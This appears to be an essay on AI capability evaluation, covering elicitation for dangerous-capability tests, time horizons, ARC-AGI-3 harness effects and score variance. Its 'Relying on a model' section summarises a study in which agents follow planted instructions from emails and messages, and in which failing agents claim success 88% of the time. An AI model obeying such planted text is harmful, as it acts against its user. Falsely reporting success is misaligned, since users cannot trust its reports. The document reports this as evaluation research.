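Signatories also have to pay for long and repeat runs, and for engineers who look for bugs or refusals that lower the scores. Where appropriate, evaluators get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) looks at what developers report about these practices, such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

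Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also defines its danger thresholds by what AI systems can do. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and doesn't specify in advance which tests will be decisive. One of its two tests for automated AI research includes a cost limit. Models would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

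OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) says that the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", but later calls the results a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer runs might reveal more. The second description is correct, because a test shows that a model can do at least what it did, but not how much more it could do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules uses similar wording, treating any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that these tests are meant to find an upper bound.

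Treating a score as an upper bound requires a further argument, and the Code's comparison with likely attackers suggests one. If evaluators with better tools, more time and fewer safeguards to get past couldn't make a model do something, attackers in a worse position probably can't either. This limits what those attackers can get from the model, but not what someone better equipped could get. The argument also stops holding once attackers catch up with the evaluators.

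### Relying on a model

Suppose a user asks an agent to change a payment app's password to one the user has picked. The agent finds an email in the user's inbox from a contact named Michael, who recommends a different password. If the agent follows Michael's advice, it has failed, even if it changes passwords correctly when nobody interferes.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on cases like this. They took 618 tasks from a simulated world with nine apps and planted up to four hazards in each:

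- a message like Michael's, from somebody with no authority to change the task
- text in a record that asks for an unrelated action
- a request for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve
- an error that leaves it unclear whether an action went through

With the user's instruction and the correct result unchanged, the average success rate fell from 69.5% without hazards to 31.3% with all of them. The strongest models tended to lose the most. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 92.5% to 29.5%, but GPT-6 Astra fell only from 90.8% to 72.5%, which moved it from fifth place to first. When agents failed with the hazards present, they claimed success 88% of the time on average, so a user can't rely on them to report failures.

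The 31.3% isn't the usual success rate either, because most tasks don't have that many hazards. If one task in ten did and the other nine had none, the average would be 0.9 × 69.5 + 0.1 × 31.3, or about 66%. The losses also depend on how the researchers built the hazards. Agents lost 3.6% of their successes when planted text was in an email and 24.3% when it was in a text message. A business would have to know how often its own agents meet such hazards before it could use these figures to predict their success rate.

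The success rate a user needs also limits how long a task they can give the model. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. Its 80% time horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, so a user who needs it to succeed four times in five would have to give it much shorter tasks.

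Many jobs need a success rate above 80%. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, so the log odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles. The log odds are 0 at the 50% horizon, about 1.39 at 80%, 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%. Extending the line through the 50% horizon of 16 hours and the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes gives a 95% horizon of about 29 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes.

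These last two figures are rough extrapolations. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the true 50% horizon is longer, the curve is flatter and the 95% and 99% horizons are even shorter. A few faulty short tasks could also distort the short end of the curve.

### Comparing models

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. The ARC Prize Foundation describes the scoring in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Apart from a cap on very fast solutions, the score for a completed level is:

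(moves a typical successful person needed / moves the model needed)²

A model that takes 20 moves where the person took 10 therefore scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over all the games, so a score of 62.7% does not mean that the model solved 62.7% of them.

As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses the conversation when it gets long. These are some of the results:

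| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely reported scores for Astra, 62.7% without the adapter and 99.9% with it, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less.

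ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the comparable one, because the Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. ARC Prize now reports and clearly labels both figures. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 99.9%, and many news reports compared this with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored earlier. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

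"The same chance" could also mean conditions that suit each model equally well, which is what Harding and Sharadin recommend. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) supports this recommendation. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, but the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

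Giving models and people the same interface also doesn't ensure a fair comparison. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember their reasoning from the previous move. In that respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the testers' conditions. With it, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median successful tester on 96% of levels. Another harness let Astra write and run its own programs, and ARC Prize attributes the results from that harness to the model and its tools together.

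Test-takers given the same conditions may still have prepared differently. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have trained on large numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. While solving one such puzzle, Gemini 3 wrote that the number 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. ARC uses this code, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A person who had practised on thousands of similar puzzles would have the same kind of advantage over someone who hadn't.

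### Two models with the same average

Dragoi and colleagues' two models, which both average 50%, also show what repeated attempts can reveal. Call the one that always solves the same half of the problems steady, and the one with a 50% chance on every problem erratic. An evaluator gives each model four independent attempts at every problem:

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
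| Ceiling: solved at least once in four attempts | 50% | about 94% |
| Floor: solved in all four attempts | 50% | about 6% |

One run of the test can't distinguish the steady model from the erratic one, but a second run usually can. The steady model gets exactly the same problems right, while the erratic one gets a different mark on about half the problems.

The difference matters even more when a job consists of several problems. If a job requires solving three random problems, both models complete about one job in eight. The steady model completes the same jobs every time, so a company could learn which ones to give it. The erratic model could complete any job, after eight tries on average, so a criminal who can check the results and try again would prefer it.

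Philippe Laban and colleagues, in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split results in a similar way. They run the same task many times and define a model's aptitude as its 90th percentile score, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. The steady model has an average aptitude of 50 and an unreliability of 0, while the erratic one has 100 for both.

When answers are either right or wrong, aptitude is roughly the share of problems that a model solves more than 10% of the time, and unreliability is roughly the share that it solves between 10% and 90% of the time. A problem solved in 15% of attempts counts the same in both measures as one solved in 85%, so an evaluator should also report the average score.

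Lia and Dipta adapt this split by measuring a ceiling, the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts, and a floor, the share solved every time. With all the hazards present, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29.5% of tasks on average and 44% at least once. The gap between its ceiling and floor was 27 points, so it solved about 17% every time. If every attempt at every task had had an independent 29.5% chance of success, it would have solved 75% at least once and under 1% every time. Its actual results are much closer to the steady model's than these figures are, so it would probably still fail many of the same tasks after a few more tries.

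Lia and Dipta say a model loses capability when it solved a task without hazards but never solves it with them. But the model has already done the same task in easier conditions, so it hasn't lost capacity in the sense of what it is able to do. "Never" also covers only four attempts. Ceilings rise and floors fall as the number of attempts grows, so two ceilings or two floors are comparable only if they come from the same number of attempts.

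### When the helper does the reasoning

The hardest objection to answer about judging a model under ideal conditions is that enough help makes the model unnecessary. The ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated this by releasing a harness that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying the moves of people who had already solved it. Any model attached to the harness would get a perfect score without working out any of the games' rules.

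Most help is harder to judge. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with one of the harnesses. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The first result shows that the model could read the grid and choose sensible moves with the right support, but not that it could have found the strategy alone.

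*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to games their builders haven't seen. The two examples only partly support this. Neither game was among the three the builders worked from, so the harness apparently carried over to one new game and failed on the other.

### Which help should count?

One limit is that whoever prepares help of any kind must finish before seeing the test questions, as in the rule for choosing prompts. This excludes the replay harness but allows a detailed strategy for ARC-like games in general, written by somebody who has studied the public ones. With such a strategy, the test would partly measure how good that person was at these games.

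The foundation therefore goes further and excludes from its official scores anything made or chosen specially for its benchmark, including tools. This rule suits its purpose of finding out how models handle problems that nobody prepared them for. The rule would be too strict for a hospital that wants to know whether a model can read scans with software built for that task.

It is also hard to enforce. The foundation gives models no tools, but a company may run tools behind its own service, where outsiders can't see them. Developers can also build into a model help that used to come from outside, as they did with chain of thought.

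A better question may be where the reasoning in the help comes from. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning adds nothing that the model didn't produce, so it removes an obstacle without supplying an answer. By this standard, Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate measure of what Astra can do. The table applies both limits to four kinds of help:

| Kind of help | Can somebody prepare it without the test questions? | Who supplies the reasoning? |
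|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model's own earlier reasoning | Yes | The model |
| A code interpreter | Yes | The model, though the computer carries it out |
| A written strategy for this type of game | Yes | Partly the strategy's author |
| A replay of human moves | No | The people who played |

Interpreting the second column requires knowing what the help contains. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so it must rely on OpenAI's account of what the software does.

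The evaluator can also test how much the harness contributes by running a much weaker model in it. Suppose a strong model scores 20% alone and 95% with a harness. If a weak model scores 90% with the same harness, the harness accounts for most of the strong model's score. If the weak model scores 5%, the harness is useful only with a strong model. This check can't always separate the two contributions, because a model and a tool may work very well together even though each is useless alone. In that case, the evaluator should attribute the score to the model and tool together.

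For dangerous capacities, the evaluator often wants to know what the model and its helper can do together. An attacker who supplies half of the reasoning is still dangerous if the model supplies the other half. Anthropic's threshold for weapons concerns how much a model would help people with basic technical backgrounds. The natural test compares people who have the model with similar people who have the same instructions and tools without it. If both groups do equally well, the reasoning came from the helper rather than the model.

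### Whose usual conditions?

Judging by usual performance avoids the problem of giving a model too much help, but usual performance is a poor definition of capacity because it depends on settings that may not have been chosen for the task. By this definition, GPT-5.6 Sol's capacity to learn the public games would have nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, even though the network stayed the same. A new default prompt could likewise remove a capacity until someone restored the old one.

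Usual conditions also differ between users. In August 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a slider that sets how much effort GPT-5.6 Sol puts into an answer, while an older version of the model stayed in OpenAI's programming tool. The model's usual performance depends partly on where people leave the slider. Lia and Dipta ran every model at its provider's default settings, which is reasonable for a study of what customers get, but providers can change those defaults at any time.

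A defender of usual performance could reply that the evaluator should name the service, version and settings. That would give a meaningful figure, and the one a customer needs. But the figure would describe how that service performs with those settings, and a customer who changed them would need a new figure.

OpenAI in effect uses both best and usual performance. It tests what GPT-5.6 can do at maximum effort, and it tests whether the model gives unsafe answers at the lowest reasoning settings, because most use is at those settings. The EU's Code similarly lists poor reliability as a propensity (something a model tends to do) rather than a capability.

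The division works well if "best performance" means performance under the best conditions, not the best single answer. Astra's 99.9% was its best result among six effort settings, but it still had to play well across a whole set of games. GPT-5.6 Sol's 44% counts any task it got right at least once in four tries. If a model solves a kind of problem 1% of the time with its default settings and 90% of the time when the harness keeps its reasoning, it has a capacity that the default results don't show. If it never gets above 1% under any conditions, changing the settings won't make it dependable.
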